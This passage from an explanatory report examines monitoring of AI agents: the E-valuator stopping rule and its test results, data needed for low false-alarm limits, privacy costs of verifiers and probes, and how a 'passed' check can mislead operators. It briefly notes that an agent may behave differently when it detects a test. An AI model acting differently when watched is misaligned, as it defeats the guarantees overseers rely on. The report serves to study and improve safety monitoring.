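For example, if 60% of runs succeed and this run's estimated chance of success is 20%, based on its scores after four steps, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6.

The last step is to choose a threshold for stopping. The method records the highest ratio that each successful past run reached, then sets the threshold high enough that few successful runs would ever cross it, with a margin for the limited number of examples. Because it uses each run's highest ratio, the limit on false alarms covers the whole run.

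The researchers tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, they allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

| Stopping rule | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the verifier's raw score is low | 84% | 60% |
| Raw score with a corrected threshold | 36% | 12% |
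| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Using the raw score broke the 40% limit. Correcting the threshold fixed that but missed most failures. Much of E-valuator's advantage therefore comes from using the whole sequence of scores. On competition mathematics, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The three other verifier-based rules needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

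These are useful savings, but the tests used much higher false-alarm rates than would be acceptable for most safety monitors. A lower limit on false alarms requires more data. With Sadhuka and colleagues' settings, choosing the threshold requires at least 116 successful runs for a 5% limit and 765 for a 1% limit. With fewer, the method never stops any run.

The paper mentions detecting unsafe runs only as future work. A safety team might prefer to limit missed harms instead of false alarms, and the method allows this by swapping the roles of good and bad runs. But the team would then need at least 116 harmful runs for a 5% limit. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, collecting them from ordinary use would take more than a million runs. The team could produce harmful runs in tests, but the guarantee holds only if those runs resemble harmful runs in real use, and the agent may behave differently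 when it detects a test.

The method also can't undo actions a run has already taken. On competition mathematics with a 30% limit, it took an average of 5.5 steps to stop a failing run. If an agent makes an irreversible payment at step three, an alarm at step five is too late. An operator would still need to check the payment before letting it through.

### Privacy

A verifier has to read the answer, which may contain more private information than the request. The request "update my savings report" reveals little, but the log of an agent that carries it out may list the user's bank transactions. If the operator uses another company's model as the verifier, that company receives the log too.

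A probe exposes less user data because it runs alongside the subject model and needs to output only a score. Training it still requires examples. Kramár and colleagues used real user traffic for their harmless examples, after removing personal data. Removing names and addresses may not be enough for long conversations or agents' logs, where the remaining details can identify someone.

People often review the alarms, so false alarms also reduce privacy. In the example with one million requests, blocking on either alarm would send reviewers 19,898 harmless conversations. Requiring both alarms would send them about 100, but would miss 14 more harmful outputs. An operator could also show reviewers only the passage that raised the alarm, though they may need the rest of the conversation to judge it.

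### How much a passed check is worth

In the same example, one request in 10,000 leads to a harmful output before any checks. When the output check runs only on flagged requests, about 14 of the 100 harmful outputs get through, so the risk for a request that passes is about one in 69,000. If the filter catches only 15% of the requests that lead to harm, that risk is about one in 11,700, barely lower than before any checks, but the user sees the same "passed" result.

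The operator may not notice the difference either. A random sample of 10,000 passed requests would contain at least one harmful output about 13% of the time with the better filter and about 58% of the time with the worse one, so even with the worse filter the operator could easily draw a sample with none. To estimate the miss rate, the operator would have to plant known harmful cases or look for missed ones by some other method.

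A passed check can also lead people to take more risks. Suppose the better system leads the operator to open the model to seven times as many users. If their requests are similar, about 100 harmful outputs will get through, as many as the original users would have caused with no checks.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a human supervisor who can't tell when a system is likely to fail may create a "false sense of security". In their example, relying on a driver to take over from a self-driving car in difficult conditions can make things worse if the driver can't recognise those conditions early enough. The same applies to a person who approves an agent's actions one by one. After 200 harmless approvals, they may stop reading closely, and a verifier's "passed" label gives them another reason to approve.

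An operator could run a system only in conditions where it is predictably safe, and reject a case if either the estimated risk or the uncertainty of that estimate is high. The operator could also use a forecast to decide what an agent may do, instead of only whether it may start. Suppose a hotel wants an agent to remove duplicate bookings. If the forecast for this task is poor or uncertain, the operator could let the agent list the duplicates but not delete them. Hotel staff would then compare each pair of bookings before removing one.
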